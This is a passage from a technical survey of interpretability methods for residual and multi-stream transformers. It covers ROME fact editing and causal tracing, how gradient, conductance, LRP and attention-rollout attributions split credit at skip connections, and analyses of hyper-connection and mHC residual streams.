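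They concluded that middle feed-forward sublayers recall facts about the subject, that their outputs add up in the stream, and that attention in higher layers copies the sum to the end of the prompt. To test this, they developed ROME, which changes a fact by editing one feed-forward sublayer. Let $k$ be the activations inside the sublayer for "Space Needle", and $W$ the matrix that turns them into its output. ROME first searches for an output $v$ that makes the model answer "Paris". It then changes the matrix to

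$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v - Wk)(C^{-1}k)^\top}{(C^{-1}k)^\top k}$$

where $C$ records which activations usually occur together. Multiplying by $k$ now gives exactly $v$, while the change for other subjects is as small as possible. On a standard test of 10,000 facts, ROME produced the new answer 99.8% of the time.

### Is the traced layer the best one to edit?

If tracing finds the layer where a model stores a fact, editing that layer should work best. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on GPT-J, a 28-layer model. For each of 652 facts, the paper compared the tracing effect at a layer with how well ROME could change the fact there. At layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit, with a correlation of −0.13. In most layers, the correlation was close to zero.

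The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. These figures slightly exaggerate the contrast, because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. That left little for tracing to explain, and much of the 94.7% may come from the gap between the last layer and the others. But tracing also added little, at most 3.2 percentage points, for other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact. It helped most when the edit had to produce the right answer from a noisy subject, a task designed to resemble tracing.

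Gradual accumulation in the stream could explain this. Suppose five middle layers each add 1 to the evidence for "Seattle", giving a total of 5. Tracing points to those layers because restoring their outputs brings the answer back. But an edit in an earlier or later layer that adds 8 for "Paris" can outweigh that total without changing any of them. ROME is well suited to making such an edit because it chooses $v$ by running the rest of the model, which accounts for what the other layers add. The edit only has to come early enough for attention to carry it to the end of the prompt. This would also explain why the last layer is a poor place to edit, since no attention layer follows it.

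In *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026), GPT-2 XL completed "Elon Musk was born in" with "South Africa", and "South" became the top word in the logit lens at layer 42. After a ROME edit at layer 17 changed the answer to "Germany", the new word was already on top at layer 24. The edit seems to have overridden the normal process rather than replaced the old fact with a new one.

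Hase and colleagues think tracing is still useful for showing where representations carry a fact, which they treat as a separate question from where an intervention can best change the answer. Tracing also correctly pointed to the last token of the subject, where ROME works better than at other tokens. But if the two questions are separate, a successful edit at a traced layer isn't evidence that the tracing was right, and many studies had used editing to check tracing results.

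Another reply is that Meng and colleagues conjectured that any middle feed-forward sublayer could store any fact equally well, and never claimed that each fact had its own layer. They based this conjecture partly on other researchers' finding that reordering transformer layers did little harm. Hase and colleagues point to evidence that arbitrary swaps do great damage. Lad and colleagues found that swapping neighbouring layers was mostly harmless in the middle of the network but could be catastrophic at the ends. This makes it plausible that nearby middle layers are interchangeable for storing facts, but not that all layers are.

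The traced layer can also change with the wording of the prompt. In GPT-2 XL, Benz and colleagues traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16 with "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", to layer 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and to layer 20 with a third phrasing. For the Space Needle's location, the traced layer moved from 18 to 14. These are only a few examples, but they suggest that tracing a single prompt locates where the model processed that sentence, which may not be a fixed place where it stores the fact.

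## How do gradient and relevance methods treat a skip connection?

Patching takes a separate run of the network for every activation it tests, whereas gradient and relevance methods score all layers at once by passing credit backward from the output. Where a skip connection joins a block's output, these methods differ in how much credit they send along each path.

### What the gradient does where routes meet

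Let $y$ be the logit we want to explain, $g_l$ the gradient of $y$ with respect to the state $h_l$, and $D_l$ the matrix of slopes of $f_l$ at the input it received. Going back one layer gives

$$\text{plain: } g_{l-1} = D_l^\top g_l \qquad\qquad \text{residual: } g_{l-1} = (I + D_l^\top)\, g_l$$

In a plain network, all the credit passes through every layer, but in a residual network some can go around a block through the skip connection, which the identity matrix $I$ represents. The block's output and the skip both receive the gradient at their sum, $g_l$, because a small change to either one changes the sum by the same amount. We therefore can't tell from the gradient alone which contributed more. Their scores differ only when we multiply the gradient by the values they carried.

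At a concatenation, each source receives its own gradient, because the next layer has separate weights for it. The dense layer from the first example had weights 0.5, 0 and −2 for the input, layer 1 and layer 2. If the gradient at that layer's weighted sum is 1, the three sources receive gradients of 0.5, 0 and −2. A residual layer with weight 0.5 would send 0.5 to all three. A source that feeds several layers receives the sum of the gradients from those layers.

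In the linear three-block network, multiplying each block's output by its gradient gives 0.36, −0.72 and 0.18, which are the blocks' total effects. Multiplying the whole state by its gradient gives 1.08 at every depth, which is the network's entire output. A state will often score higher than the blocks around it just because it contains everything added so far. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports such a gap, with gradient scores about ten times larger for the residual stream than for attention or feed-forward outputs.

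The identity term also keeps credit at the token where it started. *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* (2026) points out that skips therefore favour the latest tokens only if the output already depends mostly on them. Language models meet this condition because they predict from the last token.

### Layer conductance

The gradient at a layer can be zero even when the layer contributed to the output. Suppose a unit computes $2x$ and the next layer caps the result at 1. At an input of 1, a small change to the unit's value has no effect on the output, although the unit raised the output from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients avoid this problem by adding up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline input $x'$, such as a black image, to the real input $x$.

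Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, extended this to units inside the network. The conductance of a unit $v$ is

$$\mathrm{Cond}(v) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial v}\, \frac{\partial v}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

where $F$ is the output and $\alpha$ is the fraction of the way from $x'$ to $x$. The conductances of all the units in one layer add up to $F(x) - F(x')$. The proof uses the chain rule to write the gradient at the input as a sum over the layer's units, which works only if every route from the input to the output passes through that layer. When a skip passes the layer, the sum needs another term for the skip.

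We can see the difference in the earlier network where block 1 computes $0.1h$ and block 2 computes $h^2$. Take an input of 1 and a baseline of 0. At fraction $\alpha$, the state after block 1 is $1.1\alpha$, so the output's slope with respect to block 1's output is $1 + 2.2\alpha$. Block 1's output grows at a rate of 0.1, which gives it a conductance of

$$\int_0^1 0.1\,(1 + 2.2\alpha)\, d\alpha = 0.21$$

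The skip around block 1 has a derivative of 1 and receives 2.1. The table repeats the calculation for the other wirings. In the dense network, layer 2 receives the sum of the input and layer 1, while the output receives only the input and layer 2.

| Wiring | Output | Layer 1 | Skips past layer 1 | Layer 2 | Skips past layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.01 | 0.01 | none | 0.01 | none |
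| Residual | 2.31 | 0.21 | 2.1 | 1.21 | 1.1 |
| Dense | 2.21 | 0.11 | 2.1 | 1.21 | 1 |

In the plain network, conductance assigns the whole output to each layer, so it can compare units within a layer but can't rank the layers. In the residual network, it assigns each block only part of the output, and the blocks' scores differ. Like total effects, these scores don't divide the output into separate shares, because both blocks' scores include the 0.11 that block 1 contributes through block 2.

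*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* separates such routes by restricting where the gradient can flow on the backward pass, so that only direct effects remain, and then multiplying the gradient by the source's activation. In the example, stopping the gradient from entering block 2 lowers block 1's score from 0.21 to 0.1, the amount block 1 wrote directly to the output.

Conductance also differs from the effect of removing a block. Without block 1, the output would be 2, so the block's total effect is 0.31. Multiplying the gradient at the real input by the block's output gives 0.32, which is much closer to that effect than the conductance of 0.21. Conductance is lower because it averages over inputs where the skip carries less, and block 2 responds less strongly to a small input.

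Dhamdhere and colleagues found a similar pattern in Inception, an image network without residual connections. They removed highly ranked filters one at a time on 100 images and compared the drop in the winning score with each filter's conductance and its gradient times activation. The correlation was 0.79 for conductance and 0.92 for gradient times activation. They consider this comparison biased towards gradient times activation, because removing one filter resembles taking a gradient. When they removed filters together in order of conductance, the label changed after an average of 3.7 of the 5,484 filters.

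An earlier test of total conductance used only 100 images because the calculation was slow. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018) proved in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* that total conductance equals integrated gradients computed on the hidden layer, along the path its activations take as the input changes. Standard software can compute this, which makes it practical to measure a block and its skip separately.

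### Splitting relevance at an addition

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score backward through the network, layer by layer, as relevance. Its main requirement is conservation, meaning that each layer passes back exactly as much relevance as it received. A common version, the ε-rule, divides a unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions, according to *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025).

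At a residual addition, conservation doesn't determine the split. Suppose the skip carries 3, the block adds −1, and their sum of 2 has a relevance of 2:

| Rule | Skip | Block |
|---|---|---|
| Equal halves | 1 | 1 |
| By absolute size | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| By signed contribution | 3 | −1 |

All three rules conserve the total. Only the signed rule shows that the block lowered the result, but its shares become huge when the two parts nearly cancel, because it divides each part by their small sum.

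Otsuki, Iida and colleagues (2024), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet*, compared equal halves with the split by absolute size. If $h_s$ is what the skip carries, $h_m$ is the block's output and $R$ is the relevance of one number in their sum, the skip receives

$$R_s = R \cdot \frac{|h_s|}{|h_s| + |h_m|}$$

and the block gets the rest. They used a 50-layer ResNet and judged the resulting maps by adding pixels to a blank image, most relevant first, while recording the probability of the right class. They also deleted pixels from the full image in the same order. The score is the area under the first curve minus the area under the second, so it is high if the top pixels are enough to identify the object and removing them destroys the prediction.

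On 1,000 ImageNet pictures, their method scored 0.545, compared with 0.371 for Grad-CAM, a standard method based on gradients in the last convolutional layer, and 0.011 for their LRP baseline. On a set of bird photographs, it scored 0.582, compared with 0.457 for the best alternative.

The splitting rule explains only a small part of these gains. On ImageNet, splitting relevance into equal halves scored 0.517, and sending none through skips that leave their input unchanged lowered the score to 0.510. Rounding the finished map to a few levels, a separate step, had a much larger effect, raising the score from 0.376 to 0.510 in one version of the method. Rounding can tie two pixels but never reverses their order, and the test, as Otsuki and colleagues describe it, uses only the order. The gain must therefore come from how the test orders tied pixels, which is unrelated to skip connections.

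In a conservation check on 100 images, the relevance at each of three depths always added up to the predicted probability. This confirms that the code follows the formula, but splitting relevance equally between the skip connection and the residual branch would also pass the check. The rounding comes after this calculation and generally changes the sum, so the relevance in the final map may not add up to the predicted probability.

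Other papers treat skip connections differently. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) normalises the contributions from the skip and the block before adding them, because differences in their magnitudes otherwise produce artefacts in a ResNet's relevance maps. *A Novel Multimodal RUL Framework for Remaining Useful Life Estimation* (2025), which explains predictions of how long equipment will last, divides relevance equally at an addition. At a concatenation, it gives each input the relevance of its own part of the combined list. A dense network needs no splitting rule at a concatenation, because each number in the list comes from only one input.

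One can also avoid splitting credit at residual additions. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) starts with each component's direct share of a logit, traces the input behind that share to the earlier components that supplied it, and repeats this until it reaches the embeddings. The skip connection gets no credit of its own because the method treats the residual stream as the list of outputs that make it up. This assumes pre-norm, and post-norm would need a different decomposition.

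### Attention rollout and the equal halves

Attention rollout estimates how much each input token contributes to a token's representation in a later layer. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, treat attention weights as the proportions in which a layer mixes its tokens. If $W$ holds the weights, averaged over heads, and $V_l$ holds the token representations, the residual connection gives

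$$V_{l+1} = V_l + W V_l = (W + I)\, V_l$$

Every row of $W$ adds up to 1, and so does every row of $I$. Dividing by 2 makes the rows of the sum add up to 1 again:

$$A = 0.5\,W + 0.5\,I$$

Multiplying the matrices $A$ for successive layers gives each input token's contribution. The equal halves follow from the assumption that attention passes on each token's representation unchanged. Real attention heads multiply it by learned matrices first, which can make it much smaller or larger. Rollout also leaves out the feed-forward sublayers.

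In a six-layer transformer that predicted whether a verb should be singular or plural, Abnar and Zuidema replaced one input token at a time with an "unknown" token and measured the effect on the prediction. At the last layer, rollout's rank correlation with this effect was 0.71, compared with 0.29 for raw attention weights. Rollout differs from raw attention both in combining the layers and in adding the skip, so this comparison can't show whether weighting the skip and attention equally is right. In a DistilBERT model that judged the sentiment of film reviews, rollout's correlation with input gradients was only 0.13. Abnar and Zuidema advise caution because the method makes many simplifying assumptions.

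The assumption of equal halves can be checked, and Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, did so. They divided the output of each attention sublayer, including its skip and normalisation, into a part from other tokens and a part from the token itself. The second part includes whatever the token contributes by attending to itself. The mixing ratio is

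$$r = \frac{\lVert \text{from other tokens} \rVert}{\lVert \text{from other tokens} \rVert + \lVert \text{from the token itself} \rVert}$$

The table shows its average, in percent, on text from Wikipedia.

| How the ratio is calculated | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1 | 95.8 |
| Attention weights and skip, equal halves | 48.6 | 47.9 |
| Measured sizes, with skip | 22.3 | 19.6 |
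| Measured sizes, with skip and normalisation | 18.8 | 16.2 |

The error grows when rollout multiplies layers together. If each of 12 layers takes 48.6% from other tokens, the paths that stay at the same token through every layer keep 0.514¹², or about 0.03%, of the weight. With the measured average of 18.8%, they keep about 8%. No fixed split would be right for every token and layer, because the measured ratio in BERT-base ranged from 1.3% to 61.3%.

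As with relative norms, a small contribution can still determine the answer. Both models are post-norm and were trained to fill in missing words, so the figures may not hold for today's language models. But they are good evidence that giving the skip connection and attention equal weight greatly overstates how much attention mixes tokens in models of this kind.

The convention is still used despite this. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) applies it to vision transformers, and notes that rollout doesn't depend on which class scores highest, so its map for "cat" would be the same as its map for "dog". *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) makes a more modest claim for the method, using "information flow" only for what the rollout matrices encode, not for how the model's representations change.

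Buratti, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers*, replace the equal halves with a split that depends on the image. If $O^l$ is the representation at layer $l$ and $g$ the rescaled gradient there, the share that goes through attention is

$$\beta = \frac{\sum |g \cdot O^l|}{\sum \left(|g \cdot O^l| + |g \cdot O^{l-1}|\right)}$$

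where the sums run over all patches and dimensions. This is meant to send most relevance through the skip when a block changes little. However, if $O^l$ includes what the skip carried, as its definition suggests, a block that changes nothing has $O^l = O^{l-1}$ and $\beta = 0.5$, which brings back the equal halves. On ImageNet pictures, the method scored 0.45 on an insertion and deletion test, against 0.43 for the best alternative. Buratti and colleagues varied how the method weights attention heads but never compared their skip rule with a fixed one, so we don't know how much the rule contributed.

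### The strongest routes through BERT

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT*, used gradients to trace individual routes. They measured a route's influence by multiplying the slopes along it and averaging the product over inputs between a baseline and the real one. Trying every route would take far too long, so they searched greedily. For each input word, they chose one token position per layer to keep the influence as high as possible. Between each pair of chosen positions, they then picked either one attention head or the skip connection.

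The experiments used a 6-layer BERT on grammar tasks and a 12-layer BERT on sentiment. Skips made up 75.4% of the nodes chosen in the second step. In one example, the model had to choose between "is" and "are". The skips carried the information about whether the subject was singular or plural at the subject's token until the last layer, where a single attention head moved it to the missing verb.

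The 75.4% figure doesn't mean that skips carried three quarters of the influence, because at each step the search compared one skip with 8 or 12 separate heads. If the skip carries an influence of 1 and each of eight heads carries 0.2, the search picks the skip, although the heads together carry 1.6. The chosen routes also carried only 14–21% of the positive influence on the grammar tasks, and about 1% on sentiment.

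An ablation gives stronger evidence that the skips mattered. Lu and colleagues kept only the nodes on the chosen routes and set the others to zero. The model still got 56–89% of answers right, depending on the task, compared with about 50% for guessing. When they replaced each chosen skip with all the attention heads at that point, accuracy fell to 48–58%, even though this kept more of the model's components. Still, setting a skip to zero can hurt performance even when the skip carries no information about the input, as in the modular addition model.

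### When normalisation hides a block

Gradient methods often work badly on transformers, but the residual addition isn't the cause. In *LibraGrad*, Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024) call a function complete if multiplying each input and constant by its gradient and adding the products gives the function's output. They prove that the sum of two complete functions is also complete. A ResNet with ReLUs is therefore complete, including its skip connections.

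Input times gradient does not add up to the output when a layer multiplies or divides quantities that depend on the input. Block 2 in the earlier example multiplies its input by itself, turning 1.1 into 1.21, but the input times the slope is 1.1 × 2.2 = 2.42, twice the output. For layer normalisation, the total is too small. Making the input 1% larger leaves the output practically unchanged, so the input times its gradient adds up to almost zero.

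In a pre-norm transformer, the gradient-times-activation scores that come back through a block therefore add up to about zero, and nearly all the credit that reaches the earlier state comes through the skip connection. Even if the block used that state heavily, the total won't show it.

The usual remedy is to treat the standard deviation as a fixed number on the backward pass, as direct logit attribution does. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) proposed this rule along with one that fixes the attention weights. When the attention weights are fixed, no credit reaches the calculation that produced them. AttnLRP, a later method, divides credit between the weights and the content they select. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early versions of LRP for transformers applied such rules only inside attention, not in the feed-forward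 sublayers, so two papers that both report "LRP" may have used different methods.

Mehri and colleagues fixed or rescaled these terms in several gradient methods for vision transformers. They tested each method by deleting parts of each picture, starting with those it ranked most important, and scoring how far accuracy fell. FullGrad+'s average score over four datasets rose from 48.1 to 62.8, compared with 26.9 for deleting parts in random order. Plain input times gradient gained only 1.1 points, and on X-ray images it got worse.

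### Do the scores predict interventions?

Conservation doesn't determine which splitting rule is right, but we can test whether a method's scores predict what happens when we change the network. Attribution patching estimates the result of activation patching by multiplying the difference between two activations by the gradient. In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) replaced the gradient with coefficients from LRP, using the fixed standard deviation and similar rules for the activation functions. They added no special rule for skips. They compared both estimates with activation patching in eight language models, on 100 pairs of prompts where the model has to pick the right name.

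| Model and activation | Correlation, gradient | Correlation, LRP coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, residual stream | 0.753 | 0.968 |
| GPT-2 small, attention outputs | 0.979 | 0.962 |
| GPT-2 small, feed-forward outputs | 0.195 | 0.992 |
| GPT-2 large, feed-forward outputs | 0.006 | 0.956 |
| Qwen2-7B, residual stream | 0.230 | 0.549 |

The LRP coefficients did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons. Since both methods treat the additions alike, the improvement must come from the nonlinear parts, as Mehri and colleagues' proof would suggest. A high correlation doesn't guarantee scores of the right size, because doubling every score would leave the correlation unchanged. The method was also much less accurate for Qwen2-7B than for the smaller models.

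The best method can also depend on the task. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) scored several methods by how well the attention heads and feed-forward sublayers they rank highest preserve a model's performance. On four grammar tasks, input times gradient scored 1.10–1.26, about the same as integrated gradients at 1.10–1.27. On four arithmetic tasks, input times gradient scored only 0.14, while integrated gradients scored 0.91–1.20 and AttnLRP 0.72–1.19. The paper's own method, which learns which components to keep instead of passing credit backward, scored 1.26–1.89 on the arithmetic tasks.

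## What changes when there are several residual streams?

With a single residual stream, a block's output stays in the sum until the end. Hyper-connections replace that stream with several parallel ones, and the model learns how each block reads from them, writes to them and mixes them. The final state is still a sum with one term per block, but each term has learned weights, so lenses, additive shares and ablations need some adjustment.

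### Reading, writing and mixing

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Hyper-Connections*, start by copying each token's embedding $n$ times, usually four. The copies form the rows of a matrix $X_0$, and each row is one stream, as wide as an ordinary residual stream. Block $l$ then computes

$$X_l = H_l^{\text{res}} X_{l-1} + (H_l^{\text{post}})^\top f_l(H_l^{\text{pre}} X_{l-1})$$

- $H^{\text{pre}}$ holds $n$ read weights. The block's input is the sum of the streams, each multiplied by its weight.
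- $H^{\text{post}}$ holds $n$ write weights, which set how much of the block's output goes into each stream.
- $H^{\text{res}}$ is an $n \times n$ mixing matrix, which replaces each stream with a combination of all the old ones.

With one stream and all three weights fixed at 1, this is an ordinary residual connection. The blocks don't get wider, so the extra computation is small. In the usual version, the model computes part of each weight from the current streams, so the weights differ from token to token.

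In a language model with a billion parameters, replacing the ordinary residual connection with four streams lowered perplexity from 18.02 to 17.51. A single stream with learned weights did slightly worse than the ordinary connection, at 18.13, so the gain depends on having several streams. Zhu and colleagues also found that the inputs to neighbouring layers were less similar than in the ordinary model. They take this as a sign that each layer has more impact, but inputs can also differ just because two layers read the streams with different weights.

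### Why mixing needs a limit

The contents of the streams pass through every later mixing matrix before reaching the output. If each matrix enlarged them by 10%, they would be about 3,000 times as large after 84 blocks.

In *mHC*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) saw growth of this size in a model with 27 billion parameters. To measure how much the signal or the gradient could grow, they multiplied the model's mixing matrices together and took the largest row or column sum, ignoring signs. This measure peaked near 3,000, and the training loss jumped after about 12,000 steps.

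Their manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC) allow only mixing matrices with no negative entries whose rows and columns each sum to 1. With two streams, one such matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.75 & 0.25 \\ 0.25 & 0.75 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each row of the mixing matrix sums to 1, so every new stream is a weighted average of the old ones. The columns also sum to 1, so mixing passes on all of what each old stream held and leaves the total over all streams unchanged. Multiplying two such matrices gives another of the same kind, so the limit on growth holds at any depth. The model produces these matrices by making all the raw entries positive and then rescaling the columns and rows in turn, 20 times. The sums are then only approximately 1, but the measure of growth stayed below about 1.6 in the 27-billion-parameter model.

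The streams can still become nearly identical under this limit. The matrix above halves the difference between its two streams each time it mixes them, so about a thousandth of the difference is left after ten mixes. Streams can hold different information only if the blocks keep writing different things to them or if the mixing stays close to the identity matrix, which leaves each stream unchanged.

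The 27-billion-parameter model with mHC beat an ordinary one on all eight benchmarks tested, for example by 63.4 to 59.0 on MMLU, but took 6.7% longer to train. DeepSeek, where Xie and colleagues developed the method, has since used it in both of its V4 models, which have 1.6 trillion and 284 billion parameters (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). These models' read and write weights are always positive, so a block can't subtract one stream from another when reading.

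### Carrying a share through the mixing matrices

Write $v_l$ for the output of block $l$, $w_l$ for its column of write weights and $M_l$ for its mixing matrix. After two blocks, the streams are

$$X_2 = M_2 M_1 X_0 + M_2 w_1 v_1 + w_2 v_2$$

If the model's output step combines the streams with weights $a$, the combined state is

$$a X_2 = a M_2 M_1 X_0 + (a M_2 w_1)\, v_1 + (a w_2)\, v_2$$

Each bracket is a single number. We get a block's share of a logit by calculating it as in a model with one stream, then multiplying by that number. For an early block in a deep network, the number depends on the mixing matrices of all the later blocks.

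For example, suppose two streams each hold one number, and both start at 1. Block 1 reads their average, multiplies it by 0.5 and adds the result to stream 1, so the streams become 1.5 and 1. Block 2 reads only stream 2 and multiplies it by −0.4, which gives −0.4. The matrix above then mixes 1.5 and 1 into 1.375 and 1.125, and block 2 adds its −0.4 to stream 2, which becomes 0.725.

| How the output combines the streams | Input | Block 1 | Block 2 | Output |
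|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stream 1 only | 1 | 0.375 | 0 | 1.375 |
| Stream 2 only | 1 | 0.125 | −0.4 | 0.725 |
| 0.8 of stream 1, 0.2 of stream 2 | 1 | 0.325 | −0.08 | 1.245 |
| Sum of both | 2 | 0.5 | −0.4 | 2.1 |

Ignoring the mixing would incorrectly give block 1 a share of 0.5 in the first row. In the last row, 0.5 is correct because mixing only moves block 1's output between streams, and the sum counts both streams equally. With mHC, the mixing matrices therefore affect direct shares only if the output step weights the streams unequally.

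Block 2 never receives block 1's output here, although a single stream would have passed it on. Hyper-connections can therefore close one particular path, much as dense connections can. (In mHC the weights can come close to zero but not reach it.)

Zhu and colleagues used the same unrolling to write the input of each layer $k$ as

$$\sum_{j<k} c_{k,j}\, v_j$$

where $v_0$ is the embedding and $c_{k,j}$ is one number for each pair of layers. An ordinary residual network has $c_{k,j} = 1$ throughout, while a dense network has a whole matrix of weights for each pair. Hyper-connections lie between the two. With four streams, later layers also have only four different sums of the earlier outputs to choose from, so they can't weight every earlier output independently.

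In a 16-layer model with four streams, these numbers were usually largest for the most recent sublayers and a few of the earliest. The embedding contributed to the input of most sublayers but very little to the final state. One attention sublayer contributed almost nothing to the feed-forward sublayer right after it, so the two worked nearly in parallel. As with DenseNet's weights, though, a small number doesn't prove that the contribution was small.

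The analysis so far treats the weights as fixed, but the model computes them from the streams. Removing block 1 can therefore change how later blocks read from, write to and mix the streams, as well as what they receive. An additive share is exact for the weights recorded in one run, just as direct logit attribution is exact for a recorded normalisation scale, but the total effect of removing a block also includes the effect of the changed weights.

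In the newer model that *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes, the model calculates each block's read weights one block early, from the streams as they were before the previous block wrote to them. Removing a block therefore can't change the next block's read weights, but it can change the next block's write weights and mixing matrix.

### Which stream should a lens read?

To use the logit lens on a model with several streams, we have to decide whether to read one stream, add them up, or combine them as the model does at the end. The original hyper-connections add up the final streams. DeepSeek-V4 has a separate learned step that combines its four streams before the final normalisation, according to Raschka, and V4.1-Flash uses the read weights from its last sublayer. Copying the model's final step seems the most natural choice, but if that step uses learned weights, the model learned them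 for its final streams. At layer 10, they might give most weight to a stream that doesn't yet hold the relevant information.

The forum post *mhc interp 1 previous token heads become attention sinks* applied the logit lens to single streams and to sums of streams in models with 781 million parameters. In a model with mHC, most of the streams gave the same top word at the last layer. In a model with mHC-lite, which constrains the mixing matrices by a different method, the streams' top words were "sofa", "floor" and "end". This exploratory test used only one model of each kind, but it shows that the choice of stream can change the lens's top word.

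A Jacobian lens uses gradients, so whoever builds one must also choose how to treat weights that depend on the input. The lens collection *DeepSeek-V4-Flash* has one version that follows the ordinary gradient and another that treats the hyper-connection weights as constants. The second version also changes several other gradient rules, so comparing the two wouldn't isolate the effect of holding the weights constant.

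The bottleneck state now consists of all the streams at every token. Even if a probe can't find the colour of a car in stream 1, a later block may read it from stream 3. Likewise, patching one stream leaves the original information in the others.

### Are similar streams interchangeable?

Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, trained a model with 781 million parameters and four mHC streams, numbered 0 to 3. In its middle layers, CKA showed two groups of similar streams. To find out whether similar streams do the same job, they ran the model normally and recorded its streams and mixing matrices. They then set two streams to zero at one layer, keeping the recorded matrices, and measured the KL divergence, which is zero if two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. Finally, they restored one of the two streams and calculated how much of the damage this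 undid:

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{\text{divergence with one stream restored}}{\text{divergence with both removed}}$$

The table gives the average recovery over all layers, in percent.

| Streams removed | Restoring the first | Restoring the second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 84.4 | 58.7 |
| 0 and 2 | 80.6 | 74.8 |
| 0 and 3 | 71.1 | 66.5 |
| 1 and 2 | 58.5 | 81.1 |
| 1 and 3 | 66.6 | 82.4 |
| 2 and 3 | 72.8 | 71.5 |

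Streams 1 and 3 had fairly similar representations, yet restoring stream 3 undid about 16 percentage points more of the damage than restoring stream 1. Restoring stream 1 also helped less than restoring the other stream in both of its other pairs. This is good evidence that streams with similar representations aren't interchangeable, and another case where high CKA is a poor guide to function.

Peng and colleagues also conclude that streams 0 and 2 are redundant, because restoring either one undoes most of the damage from removing both. This is less certain, since the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change in the logits. Suppose the two streams carry different information, but each shifts the logits by the same amount in the same direction. Removing both then shifts the logits twice as far as removing one and quadruples the divergence, so restoring either stream gives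 a recovery of 75%. The measured values are close to that. The calculation is only rough because removing two streams isn't a small change, but high recovery alone doesn't prove redundancy.

Keeping the recorded mixing matrices makes the comparison cleaner, because otherwise removing a stream would also change how the model mixes the rest. But the results then leave out the effect of that change in mixing, which is part of what removing the stream would normally do.

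### One dominant stream or several?

Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov (2026), in *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections*, found that small models may hardly use their extra streams. They trained four-stream mHC-lite models, the larger with about 360 million parameters, and studied the smaller one most closely. Its blocks took most of their input from one stream and wrote most of their output back to it. That stream also grew much larger than the others.

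A crosscoder was then trained to find features that several streams share and measure how strongly each stream expresses them. From layer 4 onwards, most features were strongest in the same dominant stream, though another stream was dominant in the earliest layers.

Alimaskina and colleagues suggest that this collapse reinforces itself. All the streams start as identical copies, so nothing gives them different roles. If one happens to receive slightly more output, it grows, contributes more to what later blocks read, and receives more output in turn. Multiplying each copy by its own learned numbers, which started out nearly equal, made the streams' sizes more even and lowered the smaller model's perplexity from 26.22 to 25.65. This supports the idea that starting with identical copies contributes to the collapse.

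Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, found a different pattern in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 43 layers and 284 billion parameters. For each of its 86 sublayers, they converted the read or write weights into fractions $p_j$ that add up to 1 and calculated the effective number of streams:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_j p_j^2}$$

This measure is 1 if one stream has all the weight and 4 if all four have equal weight. It averaged 2.0 for reading and 1.8 for writing. The dominant stream changed with depth. Stream 0 or 1 had the largest read weight in 32 of the 44 sublayers in layers 0–21, and stream 2 or 3 did in 36 of the 42 sublayers after that. The streams also pointed in different directions, with an average cosine of 0.40 between them from layer 1 onwards.

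An effective number of two doesn't mean that a block needs only two streams. Fractions of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 1.9, although all four streams contribute. Zhao and colleagues tested what the model needs by changing its weights without retraining it:

| Change to DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Perplexity | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.16 | |
| Keep the three largest read weights | 11.42 | 2.4% |
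| Keep the two largest read weights | 12.51 | 12.1% |
| Keep the three largest write weights | 11.46 | 2.7% |
| Keep the two largest write weights | 12.72 | 14.0% |
| No mixing in layers 22–42 | 11.37 | 1.9% |
| No mixing in layers 0–21 | 15.78 | 41.4% |
| Average mixing matrices in layers 0–21 | 11.18 | 0.2% |

Keeping only two write weights lowered the score on GSM8K math problems from 95.8% to 58.2% but left MMLU almost unchanged, so multiple-choice accuracy did not reveal the damage, as with layer pruning. In the "no mixing" condition, Zhao and colleagues replaced the mixing matrices with the identity. Early mixing clearly matters in this model, but it hardly has to vary from token to token, because a fixed average matrix for each sublayer worked almost as well as token-dependent ones.

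Both studies found that mixing is close to the identity in most later layers, but they differ on whether one stream dominates. Model size may explain the difference, but so may training data, architecture or the way the mixing matrices are constrained. Starting with identical copies can't fully explain why one stream dominates, because DeepSeek-V4-Flash also starts that way and its streams separate within the first layers. The model of Peng and colleagues, which is larger than the small models but far smaller than DeepSeek's, also spreads its information over several streams.

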